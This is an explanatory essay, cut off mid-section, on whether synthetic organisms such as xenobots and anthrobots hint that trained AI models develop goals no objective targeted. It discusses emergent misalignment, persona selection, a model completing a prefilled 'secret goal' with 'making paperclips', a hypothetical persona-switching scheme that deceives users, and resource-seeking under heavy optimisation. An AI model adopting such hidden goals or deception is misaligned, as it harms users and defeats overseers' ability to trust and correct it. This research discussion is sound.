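# What synthetic organisms suggest about AI goals that no training objective asked for

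## The organisms, the models and the analogy between them

Xenobots and anthrobots are small living constructs that biologists grow from cells, using embryonic frog cells removed from the embryo for xenobots and adult human airway cells for anthrobots. Both move by themselves, and neither has ancestors that lived as it does. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University whose laboratory helped to make both, takes them as a warning that trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems may also develop goals that nobody trained into them. Other researchers see only abilities that frog and human cells already had, appearing in a new setting, and some would not call the behaviour goal pursuit.

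The disagreement matters for anyone trying to predict what an AI system will do. The record of a new system's training is the first place to look for its motives if the system reuses what training built, but a poor guide if it brings motives of its own.

### Xenobots and anthrobots

Xenobots are named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes the first ones. A computer tested bodies in simulation, and the researchers built the best of them from frog tissue, with heart muscle to move them. Later work dropped the design step. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* (Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind, the "basal" xenobot. The researchers cut a patch of future skin, the animal cap, from an early embryo and kept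 it in a salt solution at 14 °C. The patch became a ball with cilia (tiny beating hairs) on its surface, and by the seventh day it was swimming. The researchers added no drugs, foreign genes or scaffold, and they did not carve the tissue into shape.

The team disagrees about how new this is. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) each wrote a separate commentary on the work. Douglas Blackiston, who built the constructs, avoids the word "xenobot" and notes that biologists have reported for decades that such ciliated tissue moves. Levin describes a xenobot as a "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default once the rest of the embryo no longer influences them.

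Each Anthrobot grows from a single adult human cell. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, placed cells from the lining of the airway in a gel, where over two weeks each multiplied into a hollow ball that could not swim because its cilia were on the inside. The researchers then dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a watery dish with little to stick to. Within about a week the cilia faced outward and many of the balls had begun to move, at 5 to 50 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. Anthrobots measure 30 to 500 microns across and live for 45 to 60 days. A drug that blocks cilia sharply reduced their movement, which confirms that the cilia drive it. About half of the 2,281 balls observed never moved in three weeks, although most of those had cilia too.

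Neither procedure edits the genome, but both change the cells' surroundings. The anthrobot cells received a gel, then a different liquid, and regular doses of retinoic acid, which influences how cells develop. The xenobot cells lost the neighbours whose signals would have kept them as a flat layer of skin.

### Selection and training

A trait has a selection history if variants of it survived or died out because of what the trait did. The tight bonds between skin cells are a plausible case, because an embryo whose skin leaked would have left no descendants. Over a very long time, this kind of selection gave cells abilities such as beating their cilia, sticking together, signalling to neighbours and closing wounds, and frog cells keep these abilities in the dish.

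The xenobot as a whole has no history of selection. "There has never been selection to form a functional xenobot," Blackiston and colleagues, including Levin, wrote. This is true of basal xenobots, but the computer-designed xenobots of 2020 went through a sort of selection, because the simulation kept the bodies that moved well and discarded the rest. They are therefore weaker evidence about what unselected things do. In a recorded talk, *Intrinsic motivation in evolved engineered and hybrid systems*, Levin asks more generally what goals a being will have if it is new to the world and has no history of selection.

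A language model is a neural network that acquires its abilities through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Programmers do not set these strengths, called weights, by hand. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how good it was and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have improved it. The training objective is the quantity this process improves.

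Training happens in stages, and the objective changes from one to the next. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The usual measure of error for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The error is about 0.7 when *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. Training lowers the average error over an enormous number of predictions.

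This formula has no term for arithmetic, chess or human character, but a model that has some grasp of them predicts better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) emphasize human character in *The Persona Selection Model*. To continue a story about a man who wants his colleague's job, a model has to represent what the man wants and believes. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

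Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples or rewards to produce particular behaviour, such as that of a helpful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward score for them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from human judgements or, for tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics problems, from an automatic check.

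The objective is a rule that the training algorithm uses to grade outputs, and it stays outside the model throughout training. Weights that earn good grades may also give the model other tendencies. An untargeted disposition is a stable tendency of a trained model that its examples or rewards were not meant to produce.

### The mapping

The analogy between the two cases pairs them off as follows.

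| Organisms | Language models |
|---|---|
| Genome and cell machinery | Trained weights |
| Selection for the life of a frog (or a human) | Training objective |
| Removal from the embryo (or the airway) | A new use, or further training |
| Behaviour that selection never favoured | Untargeted disposition |

The first pairing is attractive because both the genome and the weights allow more than one outcome. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* illustrates how the same frog genome yields a tadpole in one context and a xenobot in another. Likewise, one set of weights will continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, depending on the text the model receives. Both also carry traits from their past into new settings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that fine-tuning assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas and so passes on the values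 in those fragments. The assistant might then value things its developers never intended, much as skin cells bring their cilia into the dish whether or not anyone wants the resulting organism to swim.

The third row of the table covers two events, an unfamiliar prompt and further training. An unfamiliar prompt leaves the weights unchanged, just as removing cells from the embryo leaves their DNA unchanged (though the cells do switch on different genes). Further training changes the weights, so it matches less closely, but much of the evidence about untargeted dispositions comes from it.

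Levin applies the organism findings to AI in *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, an essay that appeared under the name mlevin77. He claims that the intrinsic motivations of a system "may have little to no relationship with what we force a system to do". One can accept the mapping without accepting this claim. The mapping implies only that a system shaped for one set of circumstances may do unplanned things in another, which few people dispute. Levin's further claim is about where those things come from, which the table does not cover.

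### Three meanings of "outside the objective"

The phrase "outside the training objective" is ambiguous, and some of the analogy's apparent strength comes from switching between its meanings. People sometimes use it for behaviour that the objective did reward but the developer never wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company found that two thirds of the mentions came from a "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward meant to encourage a playful style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

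A behaviour can also be a by-product of what training rewarded, and the goblins are an example of this too. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply, as in answers with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. Some of the model's own outputs soon went back into the examples for supervised fine-tuning. From then on imitation taught the word directly, so the habit was no longer purely a by-product. Other by-products can be much more harmful. Models that learn to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

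Finally, training may have neither rewarded nor penalised the behaviour. The emotional language of AI assistants may be an example. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful material and joy at finishing a hard piece of debugging, and they know of no way in which fine-tuning would directly encourage this. Not knowing of an incentive is weak evidence that there was none, since OpenAI did not know of any incentive for goblins until it audited its rewards. Marks and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned from human text during pretraining how a person in the assistant's position would sound. If so, the emotional language is a by-product of good prediction, which the pretraining objective rewards, even though the fine-tuning objective neither rewards nor penalises it. A claim that a behaviour is "outside the objective" therefore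 needs to specify which objective.

The swimming of xenobots and anthrobots most resembles a by-product. Cilia occur naturally on the skin of tadpoles and in the human airway, and a loose ball of tissue with beating cilia on its surface will tend to move. In a paper by Blackiston and colleagues, Levin grants that familiar features such as cilia and adhesion proteins, working in new ways, can explain such capacities once they have been discovered. The effect of anthrobots on damaged tissue is harder to classify. When they settle in a scratch across a sheet of human nerve cells, the gap beneath them closes. Levin calls this an intrinsic motivation because nobody selected, trained or designed the anthrobots to do it. That would put it with behaviour that was neither rewarded nor penalised, unless the repair follows from something that airway cells already do.

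The organisms do not resemble the goblin habit under the Nerdy prompt. Natural selection has no developer whose intentions it could fail to meet, so a basal xenobot has nothing equivalent to a badly chosen reward. Such rewards cause a large part of what goes wrong in AI training, and studying frog cells does not help explain those failures.

### What counts as a goal

A disposition need not be a goal. Under the working definition, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach from different starting points, and by different means when it meets obstacles. This definition does not require consciousness or assume anything about how the system came to be as it is. A model that mentions goblins too often has a verbal habit, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it worked around obstacles to mentioning them.

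Levin uses the word in much this sense and gives examples from animal development. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a leg, the cells at the stump grow until the leg is complete and then stop, wherever the cut was. Levin's laboratory also scrambled the faces of tadpoles, putting the eyes on the back of the head and the mouth off to one side. The tadpoles still became largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual paths until the face was right. If each organ had moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled too.

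Millions of years of selection shaped these goals, so they illustrate the test but don't show that an unselected system would pass it. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a xenobot or a language model by changing its starting point, blocking its usual route, and checking whether it still reaches the same state. Passing is a matter of degree, since a heater with a thermostat passes a mild version and no rule sets how many starting points or obstacles are enough.

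In a stricter sense, a system has goals only if reaching them helped its kind persist in the past, or if it is a body that must keep itself going. By that standard, an axolotl has goals, but it is doubtful that a language model does. A xenobot is a hard case because it is alive but has no ancestors of its own kind.

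## The view that new systems have motives from neither selection nor design

Levin argues that new bodies and new machines have motivations that do not come from any of the sources engineers and biologists usually use to explain a system's behaviour. Those sources are design, learning from rewards, selection that favoured ancestors with the same behaviour, and the physics of the system's body, which explains part of what it does. He uses "motivation" broadly, to mean any large-scale cause of a system's behaviour.

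### The computational cost argument

Levin's case depends on systems with no evolutionary past of their own, which rules out many of his laboratory's best-known results. For example, his team disturbed the electrical signals among flatworms' cells and got the worms to regrow heads shaped like those of other species, separated from them by 100 to 150 million years of evolution. As Levin points out, those species already have such heads, so selection can still explain the shapes. Xenobots and anthrobots are better examples because nothing like them had lived before biologists made them.

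From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Competent systems cost effort to produce. Someone has to write the code, evolve the system over many generations, or train it.
2. Evolution paid this cost for the frog, over millions of years in which badly built frogs left fewer descendants.
3. Nobody paid it for the basal xenobot. No xenobots existed for selection to act on, and the researchers neither programmed nor trained the cells.
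4. Xenobots nevertheless do specific things, and do some of them well.
5. The usual way of accounting for competence therefore leaves out a source.

In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin puts the argument as a question: "when did we pay for this?" By "pay" he means the organisms and time that natural selection uses up in its search for a working design, as it tries variants and loses most of them. A design that works without any trials seems to have required no such search.

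In *Platonic Space discussion 3*, a roundtable on his podcast Thoughtforms Life, Levin gave a simplified example of how this could happen. Suppose that the fittest shape in some world is a particular triangle, and that evolution needs *n* generations to find each angle. Finding all three separately would take 3*n* generations. But the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so two of them determine the third, and the search takes only 2*n*. Levin calls such savings "free lunches", or more carefully a "heavily discounted lunch", because something still has to build the triangle.

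Levin wants to explain specific behaviours of synthetic organisms. When xenobots swim among loose skin cells, they push the cells into piles, and the piles mature into new xenobots that do the same. Levin knows of no other creature that reproduces this way. Anthrobots switch among four types of movement, and he asks why there are four rather than one or ten, when no anthrobot ever competed with another. His argument does not depend on xenobots having minds. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, he makes no claim yet about their goals or intelligence, because he thinks that watching behaviour cannot settle such questions.

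Levin often hears that evolution produced the xenobot's abilities in the course of producing the frog, since both have the same genes. He has two replies. The first is that this answer has "zero explanatory value", because one could credit evolutionary history just as easily if anthrobots had ten types of movement or had never moved at all. The second is that it gives up what made evolutionary explanations useful, their ability to link a particular trait to a particular past environment. For example, a biologist can say that a moth is the colour of bark because birds ate the moths that stood out. If selection for life as a frog also produces balls of skin that copy themselves, that link is weak, and we can infer little from the past environment about what else to expect.

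The first reply works against a bare appeal to history but not against a detailed one. For example, if xenobots gather cells because their cilia push them around and loose skin cells stick together, then stopping the cilia should stop the gathering, so the explanation could be shown to be false. The second reply expects too much of evolutionary theory, which predicts a tight link to past environments for traits that selection favoured because of their effects, but not for everything else an organism can do.

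### General-purpose machinery

A deeper problem with the argument is that it assumes each behaviour requires separate work, when evolution and engineers often produce one mechanism with many uses. A calculator that accepts eight-digit numbers can add about 10¹⁶ different pairs of them, most of which nobody has ever added. Its designers didn't have to work on each sum separately, because the same adding circuit handles them all. Cells may be similar. Their machinery for sticking together, sensing neighbours and correcting errors can work in many arrangements, including ones that never occurred in the wild.

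Some of Levin's own examples point this way. Eight to ten cells normally cooperate to form the hollow of a kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself and produced the same hollow by a different molecular mechanism. Selection had presumably never acted on cells that large, but it had produced cells that could adapt to the change in size. Levin says in Hbar Journal's *A Cure For Mind-Blindness* that evolution "doesn't make solutions to problems; it makes cognitive exploration vehicles". If so, evolution has already produced a general ability to deal with the unfamiliar, and the xenobot is one more use of it.

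Levin would probably reply that plasticity is not enough of an explanation. In the Thoughtforms Life roundtable he asks for a theory of why selection for one set of features should also yield something that works in an arrangement nobody has tested. Nobody can derive the xenobot from a frog cell the way an engineer can explain why an adding circuit handles every sum. He would probably also ask how the machinery came to be so general. Networks of chemicals that switch one another on and off can learn in at least six simple ways, including the conditioning Pavlov found in dogs. Levin holds that this ability follows from the mathematics of networks and is older than selection, which only improved it.

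Biologists do lack the theory Levin asks for, and he is right to want one. But a failure to predict four types of movement is not evidence that they came from something other than selection or design, and Levin's own proposal does not predict the number either. It is also hard to say what "works" means for an anthrobot, because nobody stated in advance what a good one should do. Almost anything it does can therefore look like success, and about half of them never move. The mathematics of networks would have helped the frog as much as the xenobot, so it gives no reason to think that the xenobot has a source of motives that the frog lacks.

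The cost argument also leaves out the experimenters' work. Levin told Thought Economics that the cells stay in "basically the same environment" as before, without their neighbours. That description omits the gel, the retinoic acid and the change of dish that anthrobots need. Experimenters had to find these inputs, though they are small compared with millions of years of selection.

Levin accepts that the origins of a behavior are hard to account for in biology, where an undiscovered mechanism may always turn up, so he has turned to short sorting programs, in which every instruction is visible. Applied to the organisms alone, his argument shows that biologists cannot predict some of what the organisms do. General-purpose machinery could explain that behavior as well as a new source of motives could.

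### A space of patterns

Levin suggests that the missing source is mathematics, or something that includes it. Some cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he gives the usual explanation that these cycles keep the insects out of step with their predators. A cicada with a 12-year cycle could meet predators that peak every two, three, four or six years each time it emerged, but 13 and 17 are prime. Selection explains why the cicadas have prime cycles, but neither selection nor physics explains why 13 is prime.

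His other favourite example is the intricate, almost organic-looking image produced by repeatedly applying a formula of six or seven characters to complex numbers. No selection process removed images that looked different, and different physical constants at the Big Bang would not have changed the image.

In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin counts mathematical facts, such as which numbers are prime, as causes. He adopts the definition that A causes B if changing A would have changed B, and reasons that if the primes were different, the cicadas would have had different cycles. This definition is hard to apply to mathematical facts, because nobody can describe a world in which 13 isn't prime, whereas we can imagine changing a predator's cycle and work out what the cicadas would do.

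Many mathematicians believe that they discover truths in an ordered realm independent of the physical world. Levin calls this realm the "Platonic space", though he departs from Plato and expects to change the name. In his preprint *Ingressing Minds*, he adds that the space also contains patterns of behaviour and even kinds of minds. He describes bodies and machines as "pointers" into the space. Building one lets certain patterns enter the physical world and affect what that body or machine does. A new kind of body can reach patterns that no earlier body reached, so on this view a xenobot, and perhaps an AI system, can have motives that come from neither selection nor design. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* classes the theory as dualist and panpsychist, meaning that it places mind partly outside the physical world and also finds it almost everywhere. Levin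 calls the theory very unconventional and does not claim that his collaborators share it.

Most scientists would prefer to call the xenobot's behaviour "emergent", meaning that many parts follow simple local rules and the whole does something surprising. Levin objects that people who use the word are often only noting their surprise, which leaves researchers with a list of odd facts that happen to hold. If the patterns form an ordered space, knowing some of them should help researchers find others, much as the periodic table let chemists predict undiscovered elements.

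The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman showed that random networks can have orderly properties that nobody selected, which is known as "order for free". According to Footnotes2Plato's *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, Levin regards those findings as a small part of a larger phenomenon and expects whole policies of behaviour to arise without selection too.

At the roundtable, one participant objected that nobody had said where the forms are stored or how an organism consults them, and that without this the proposal is indistinguishable from the ordinary view that mathematics, physics and biology have rules. Levin offered no mechanism, but answered that his group concentrates on what comes out and is trying to measure whether simple systems produce more than anyone put into them.

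Such a surplus would be worth knowing about, but measuring it would not show where it came from. The complaint about emergence also does not favour a non-physical space in particular, because a researcher who believes only in the physical world can look for order among the behaviours of networks too, rather than settle for a list of surprises.

### Language and a model's own motives

Levin bases his claim about AI on the difference between what developers make a system do and what else it does. Developers make a language model produce language, but Levin suspects that we can learn little from this about any motives the model may have of its own, and that "language may be a red herring". He compares language models to the sorting programs, which have to sort numbers but, on his account, also do things that no instruction calls for.

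Levin argues that evolution has kept people's speech fairly close to their thoughts, although the match is imperfect, which is why lie detectors exist. Nothing similar guarantees a match in a language model. When a chatbot says that it is only a language model and has no mind, its developers made it say so, and the answer is poor evidence either way. Levin told Thought Economics that he does not know whether the match between a model's words and its motives is "pretty good, zero, or somewhere in between".

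He means motives that training neither required nor ruled out. They differ from what he calls "perverse instantiation", in which a system follows the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. The room for such motives depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a motive that distorted the model's predictions would usually raise the error, so training would work against it. Reinforcement learning often leaves more room because it scores whole answers. If two ways of solving a problem both earn a score of 1, the reward doesn't determine which one the model will prefer. There is even more room in situations that never came up in training.

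A model's motives must have some connection to its language, though, because a language model acts on the world by writing text, even when it runs a program or sends a message. A motive that never affected the text would never affect anything else. It might show in which of two equally good answers the model gives, or in how long it keeps at a task. The model's *description* of itself may still be unrelated to the motive. The sorting programs fit this narrower reading, since Levin's group found the extra behaviour in how the programs rearranged the numbers, which is the task they were written to do.

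Levin advises people who build AI to be "less Skinner and more Piaget". The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, while Jean Piaget studied how children's thinking develops as they explore the world. Levin wants developers to find out what a system is inclined to do on its own and how far they can cooperate with it, though they can still use reward functions under this approach.

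### The modest claim and the metaphysical one

This advice depends on the modest claim that developers should expect new systems to have some motives nobody aimed for and should test for them. Levin combines it with the metaphysical claim that such motives come from a non-physical space of patterns. The modest claim does not depend on the metaphysical one, as his own method of testing shows.

He described the method on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The experimenter first guesses what space the system is working in, which might be the floor of a dish or the possible states of a cell's genes, and then guesses what the system is trying to reach. The experimenter then runs the obstacle test for goals by putting a barrier in the system's way.

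No step in this procedure depends on where the goal came from. A researcher who thought a model's odd preferences were left over from its pretraining text could run the same test and would have the same reason to believe the result. Levin himself insists, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, that one has to determine by experiment, not from prior philosophical commitments, what kind of system one is dealing with. Finding an untargeted motive in a language model would not be evidence for the pattern space, because people who reject the space expect such motives too.

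Levin does not always keep to his own barrier test. When anthrobots close a gap between nerve cells, he calls this an intrinsic motivation because nobody selected, trained or designed them to do it. That reason concerns the origin of the behaviour, but the barrier test is about its persistence. A new alloy might also rust in a way that nobody selected, trained or designed it to, and no one would say it has a motive. To count the repair as a goal in the working sense, someone would have to put an obstacle between the anthrobots and the gap and see whether they still closed it.

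## The view that unselected behaviour reuses what selection or training built

Many biologists would answer Levin's question about where the xenobot's behaviour came from by citing the frog's evolution. Selection built the cilia, the bonds between skin cells and the signals that cells use to adjust to their neighbours, although it never favoured a free-swimming ball of skin. These parts keep working as before in a new arrangement, and the result can look like a new ability. Similarly, an AI model may have a disposition that no reward favoured, even though training built all the abilities and associations behind it.

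The claim also covers how the parts respond to one another, since a list of parts would explain little. Cells that can close a wound in a tadpole must already react to an open edge, and they may react in the same way to an edge that a biologist has just cut. Physics and geometry also affect what a given arrangement of cells will do. People who hold this view deny only that the behaviour needs some further source.

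### By-products and later reuse

Biologists were arguing about unselected traits long before anyone made a xenobot. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised colleagues who broke an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each one. Their counterexample was the spandrel, the tapering triangular space between two neighbouring rounded arches that support a dome. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, mosaics of the evangelists fill these spaces. Gould grants in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the spaces suit the evangelists wonderfully, but they are by-products of the arches and nobody built them for that purpose.

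The third angle of Levin's triangle is a spandrel in this sense, since it follows from the two angles that evolution had to find. Levin and Gould therefore agree that some features follow automatically from others. But Levin treats the geometry as an additional cause, whereas on the reuse view, explaining the arches also explains the spandrels.

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, gave terms for what may happen to such a feature later. An adaptation is a trait that selection built for the job it does now. An exaptation also helps its owner survive or reproduce, but it arose for some other reason. Selection may have built it for a different job, as perhaps happened with feathers, which may have kept animals warm before birds used them to fly. Or the trait may have begun as a by-product with no job.

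Their most detailed example of a possible by-product is the spotted hyena. The female's clitoris is as large as the male's penis, and her fused labia look like a scrotum. When two hyenas of a clan meet, each lifts a hind leg and they sniff each other's genitals. The zoologist Hans Kruuk concluded that the female's organ had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that selection had favoured large, dominant females and so raised their levels of androgens (male sex hormones). High androgen levels before birth can also enlarge the clitoris and fuse the labia, as happens in some human girls with overactive adrenal glands. If so, the organ would have appeared whether or not it was useful, and hyenas would have begun using it in greetings afterwards.

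Biologists can test this hypothesis's claim about hormones. Racey and Skinner found in 1979 that female spotted hyenas had as much androgen in their blood as males. In two related species, the females had much less androgen than the males, did not dominate them and had ordinary genitals. This fits the by-product account, but Gould and Vrba acknowledged that the causes could run the other way. Selection for the greeting could have raised androgen levels, which then led to large size. When later experimenters gave pregnant hyenas drugs that block androgens, the hyenas' daughters still grew a penis-like clitoris, so androgens are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

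The greeting alone could not have shown which account is right, because we cannot infer a trait's origin from its present use. Likewise, when anthrobots close a gap between nerve cells, the repair looks useful, but we cannot tell from that whether it comes from a wound response in airway cells, the mere presence of a bridge of living tissue or something else.

Gould and Vrba also recount a nineteenth-century dispute that closely resembles the one over xenobots. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could build only what was immediately useful. He believed that people in what he considered primitive societies had brains as good as anyone's but left most of their capacity unused, so he concluded that selection had not built the human brain. Darwin saw that selection can build a brain for one set of tasks, and that such an intricate structure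 will then be able to do countless other things. Levin's argument about xenobots has the same flaw as Wallace's, since both infer that abilities beyond what selection required must have another source.

Some biologists think the term "exaptation" was a mistake. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) gives the example of penguins, whose flippers are modified wings, and argues that a change of function does not call for a new term. This objection is reasonable for wings, which were adaptations before and after the change, but weaker for traits that began as by-products, which Gould and Vrba considered the more important case. The dispute is about vocabulary, and both sides accept that evolution builds on existing traits.

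Strictly speaking, a xenobot's swimming is a by-product rather than an exaptation, because it has not helped a line of xenobots to survive. "Reuse" is also slightly misleading, because in evolution selection spreads a useful by-product and then refines it, and nothing comparable has happened in the dish. Fine-tuning is closer to the evolutionary case, because it adjusts abilities left over from pretraining for a new task.

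### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have developed this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, into what they call the persona selection model. In their account, fine-tuning selects and refines one of the many personas a language model learns in pretraining, the Assistant. Even before fine-tuning, a language model can serve as a crude assistant. Given text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it continues with what such an assistant would probably write. Fine-tuning then changes what kind of assistant that is.

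Marks and colleagues compare the process to weighing evidence. For each training example, one asks what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Characters likely to give it become more probable, and the others become less so. With *c* for a character, *x* for the request and *y* for the answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*)

where P(*c*) is the character's probability before the example. To take invented numbers, suppose the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and is otherwise well-meaning. A malicious programmer would slip a certain security flaw into the code half the time, and a well-meaning one only 1% of the time. After one training example that contains the flaw, the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 34%. After a second, it is about 96%.

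According to the persona selection model, emergent misalignment occurs because a malicious character has other traits besides bad coding habits. In the text from which the language model first learned, people who sabotage software may also lie or talk about harming others, so those traits become more likely too, even though no fine-tuning example contained them. The persona selection model gives the same explanation for why a language model that learned to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states. This reasoning resembles Gould and Vrba's hypothesis that, in hyenas, selection for one effect of a hormone also produced its other effects.

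The formula is an idealisation. Training adjusts weights without calculating the probability that anyone is malicious, and Marks and colleagues think the data do not support a strict reading of fine-tuning as updating on evidence. They also do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character or that fine-tuning cannot teach new skills. For example, Claude had to learn the special format it uses to call other software after pretraining, because no character in the pretraining text knew it.

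In one of their examples about goals, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, saying that it should not reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a common example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's fine-tuning rewarded such a goal. The experiment is better evidence of where the content of a professed goal comes from than of whether Claude had one, because the researchers' opening words already implied that it did.

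Marks and colleagues use the forelimbs of vertebrates to illustrate why training would adapt a character instead of building a new set of motives. Evolution turned the same bones into arms, wings and flippers rather than producing a new kind of limb from scratch. A pretrained model already has flexible machinery for simulating people who pursue aims in all sorts of circumstances. Fine-tuning mostly trains it to talk as a helpful and knowledgeable person might, so a modest adjustment to that machinery is enough.

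Measurements inside models support part of this account. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity detected emotional content equally well before and after later training. That training rearranged the learned representations of emotion but did not create them. Not all representations are reused, though. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that some representations, less than 1% of those examined, were specific to the fine-tuned model. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited representations may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

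### Two open questions

Marks and colleagues do not know whether later training gives an AI system goals beyond those of the character it simulates. Such goals are possible in principle, because neural networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so they had no characters to reuse. At one extreme, a language model might have alien aims of its own and only act as the Assistant. At the other, it might have no aims at all and resemble an operating system on which the Assistant runs.

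There are also possibilities in between, including one where studying the character could mislead. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives its users even though neither character lies, since Bob does not know about the 2024 Olympics.

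In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in the user's voice that announced a coin toss. Heads meant a task that Claude usually prefers, a simple probability problem, and tails meant one that it avoids, a program for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Claude favoured the outcome with the preferred task across many variants, while the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Fine-tuning had evidently affected more than the Assistant's own lines, but the experiment does not show why. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have preferences that do not belong to any character.

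The other open question is whether the persona selection model will still hold as training after pretraining grows. Reinforcement learning gives a system more chances to acquire aims that no character in its pretraining text had. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

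Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on as many about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, their scores differed in the expected order. On tests in which the models carried out tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly, and on most conversation tests the copy given bad examples did about as well as the copy given good ones. OpenAI tried only one collection of documents and notes that the collection may have been too small.

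Anthropic had more success with stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, which improved behaviour even on tests very unlike the training material. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits poorly with the theory, which Lindsey helped to write, that fine-tuning selects a whole character, since a change in one trait should then usually affect others.

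### What would count against reuse

The reuse view is easy to defend after the fact. If models trained on insecure code had remained harmless, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the models had learned to simulate a careless one. The formula still allows such explanations. It implies that malicious characters become more probable if they write such code more often than the average character, but the size of the increase depends on how common each type is in the pretraining text. A real prediction would require estimating these frequencies before training the model.

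A behaviour that no component ability or learned association explains would count against the view. For instance, if anthrobots steered towards a chemical that airway cells cannot detect, the cells' existing abilities would not explain it. Researchers would need to list the relevant abilities and associations in advance, since otherwise a supporter could always add another to explain the behaviour.

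For language models, the view has a narrower and a broader version. Persona selection, the narrower one, traces a system's motives to characters in the pretraining text, so a goal that reinforcement learning built from scratch would be an exception to it. Such a goal would not refute the broader claim that some stage of training built every part of the behaviour. The broader claim is therefore more likely to be true, but it is less useful to a developer.

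A more practical test is to change the components and see whether the behaviour changes, as experimenters did by blocking the hyenas' androgens. If Claude names paperclips as its secret goal because of stories about AI takeover, a model that never read those stories should name a different one. Early tests of this kind support the reuse view. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that identical fine-tuning can produce different values in models that had previously read different documents. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants took on the habits of the story characters that most resembled an assistant.

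*A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that some tendencies may be so useful for reaching other goals that heavy optimisation always produces them. Seeking resources is a plausible example. Such a tendency would appear whatever characters the model had learned, so persona selection would not explain it, but the rewards still could. It would challenge the broader claim only if it persisted when researchers changed both the text and the rewards.

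## The view that a goal needs selection or self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists doubt that xenobots or language models pursue goals at all, though under the working definition even a thermostat does so in a mild way. These critics think a real goal requires a further fact that makes the behaviour *for* something, as a heart is for pumping blood. The selected-effects theory explains the heart's purpose by its evolutionary past, while the organisational theory explains it by the heart's present role in keeping alive the body that sustains it.

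Both are theories of function, or purpose. On either theory, a behaviour aims at a result only if its function is to bring about that result. Each theory implies that at least one side of the analogy between synthetic organisms and AI has no goal.

### Purposes from the past

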